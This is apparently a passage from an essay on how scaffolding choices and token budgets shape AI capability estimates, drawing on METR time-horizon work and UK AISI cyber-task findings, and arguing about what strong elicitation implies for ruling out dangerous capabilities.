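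On Cybench, a set of security tasks, the low- and high-elicitation forecasts for January 2026 were only 11 points apart, at 55% and 66%. Pimpale and colleagues suggest that people had put far less work into scaffolds for Cybench. A small gap can therefore mean that a model does well with little scaffolding, or that nobody has worked hard on scaffolds for those tasks.

### METR's choice of scaffold

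METR avoids some of these difficulties in its time horizon estimates by letting the scaffold vary while keeping the procedure for selecting it the same. METR fits a logistic curve to an agent's success rate against the time human experts need for each task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR staff first try a new model on a small development set, where they choose among scaffolds such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and fix failures they consider spurious. They then run the chosen set-up six times on each task in a larger, separate test set, look for cheating and check that the agent had enough tokens. The separate test set prevents selection bias, but two models' horizons are comparable only if staff searched about equally well for a good set-up for each.

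METR didn't put equal effort into eliciting each model's capabilities in its original study. Most models ran in one scaffold, which METR modified slightly for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* adds that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and less on the others, and that it treats its published horizons as reasonable lower bounds. Even if every point on a trend is a lower bound, the slope can be too steep. Suppose two models have true horizons of one hour and four hours, a difference of two doublings. If the evaluator measures the first at half an hour because its scaffold was poorly tuned, but measures the second correctly, the trend shows three doublings.

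METR (2026) also tested whether commercial scaffolds would have given longer horizons, comparing Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe uses one model call for strategic advice, several to propose actions and more to rate the proposals, then carries out the best one. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

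The products' design may explain why they didn't do better. Programmers mostly use them interactively, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. METR acknowledges that its connections to both products were rough and that better prompting might have helped moderately. When METR raised the token budget for Opus in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, the preliminary horizon barely changed.

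This is fair evidence against a large hidden gain from those two products, but not against a moderate one. The comparison also undermines any general assumption that leading products get the best performance from a model. Even among METR's own scaffolds, the best choice depended on the model, since preliminary results favoured ReAct for Opus and Triframe for GPT-5. Using either scaffold for both models would have shifted the comparison between them.

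In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved its evaluations from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, and very old ones such as GPT-2 would have needed substantial scaffold changes. The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, yet the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, so small shifts in individual estimates can noticeably change a trend. METR now shows the two versions as separate series, but because the tasks and the software changed together, the difference between the series doesn't isolate the effect of elicitation.

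### Token budgets at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a form of unequal elicitation that persists even when every model gets the same scaffold and budget. In July 2025, AISI published its protocol for elicitation experiments to help calibrate risk assessments. Its more recent work focuses on how many tokens an agent may use before the evaluator stops it.

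AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports tests in which the institute and the security company Irregular gave agents much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and had the scaffold condense old material so that long runs could continue. About 8% of its tasks could be solved only with a budget between 10 and 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models gained more than older ones.

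AISI's *More compute, more capability* explains why giving every model the same token limit affects newer models more. Tasks that take people longer also take agents more tokens, and an hour-long task needs millions of tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which newer models might have solved but older ones would mostly have failed anyway. Raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the best models' estimated 80% time horizon on cyber tasks from about 2 hours to about 14.

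The token limit also changes the apparent speed of progress. AISI estimated that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, it found a trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If a horizon doubles every 4.7 months, making its trend 60% steeper on a logarithmic scale would shorten the doubling time to 2.9 months. Better elicitation widens the gap between old and new models here, but it narrowed the gap in the two-by-two example. Giving every model the same budget makes the comparison fair at that budget, but the measured rate of progress still depends on the budget chosen.

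AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and reports how scores change with the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the technical paper behind these findings, applies the same three techniques to every model and benchmark. Agents get 5 to 30 million tokens, the scaffold summarises earlier work once the running record passes 130,000 tokens, and an agent may submit up to 999 answers to a task. A second language model ends the run if three or more submissions in a row amount to the same answer.

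More tokens don't always help. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. In METR's test with 32 million tokens, even some long software tasks showed little benefit. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. AISI's cyber results also can't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's, because an agent can use very large token budgets only with a scaffold that condenses its record.

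### Ruling out a dangerous capability

These findings matter most for judging whether a model is dangerous. One successful set-up is enough to show that a model can carry out a cyberattack, but the claim that it can't covers every set-up a capable adversary might build. Judging a model safe on those grounds therefore requires the strongest plausible elicitation. A forecast of how much a model will help ordinary programmers should instead be based on the product they will use, with its normal budget and a person checking the work.

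No finite set of scaffolds proves a ceiling, because the best score so far is only the best of the scaffolds that somebody has tried. Suppose an evaluator tries n scaffolds and outsiders later try k more. If each is equally likely to be the best of them all, the chance that an outsider finds a better one is

k / (n + k)

If the evaluator builds ten scaffolds, outsiders build 90, and each is equally likely to be the best, there is a 90% chance that the best one comes from an outsider. This assumption favours the evaluator, because outsiders can study the first ten scaffolds and improve on them.

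The improvement may still be small. If scaffold contributions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, the best of 100 scaffolds is on average about 0.5 logits better than the best of ten, which would raise a 5% success rate to 8%. But this calculation only covers adding scaffolds of the same kind. AISI gives a hypothetical case in which a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of 2.1 logits. A change like this larger token budget could move a model past a risk threshold that it would not reach through a search among similar scaffolds.

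A score that has stopped rising also shows only the limit of one set-up, which may not be the model's limit. A larger total budget couldn't have helped Lewis's plain configuration once its small context window was full, yet the same weights solved many more tasks in the managed configuration. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", the token budgets beyond which a model stops reaching harder tasks. These can at least be used to identify tests that ended too early.

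Evaluators can leave a margin between the measured score and the level that would worry them. METR judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5 partly because of its time horizon, which METR estimated at 162 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. A better scaffold that doubled the estimate would raise it to 324 minutes, still inside the interval, but a sevenfold gain like the one AISI measured on cyber tasks would raise it to almost 19 hours. An interval for sampling error may therefore be much too narrow to cover the uncertainty about elicitation. The comparison doesn't show that METR was wrong, because the two measures differ in tasks and in required reliability.

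### Does extreme elicitation overstate the risk?

Critics of such testing can reply that few attackers have an evaluator's time, skill or money. A model that succeeds only after specialists have spent weeks tuning a scaffold is less dangerous than one that succeeds for anyone with an account. An agent allowed to submit 999 answers also gets more attempts than a real target might allow, since a failed attack can alert the defender.

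Forecasts based on benchmark scores can also overstate how useful AI agents will be in practice. METR (2026) had maintainers from three of the 12 software projects in SWE-bench Verified review AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on what the models can do, and the result transfers poorly to attackers, who need working code but not a maintainer's approval.

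The argument from cost is weaker than it sounds, at least for tokens. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, a success would cost about $33. A lone criminal can therefore afford some budgets that are far above the usual benchmark settings. The weeks of specialist work needed to build a scaffold are a more serious barrier, but publishing the scaffold removes it for everyone else.

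The reply is therefore a good reason to estimate how many people could use a capability and how much they would have to pay, but not to leave the capability unmeasured. If a model fails even with the strongest elicitation, that supports a judgement of low risk, with some margin in case better methods are found. If it succeeds, the cost and expertise required help determine how urgent the danger is. A test under weak elicitation can't distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one that needs $10 worth of tokens to show it.
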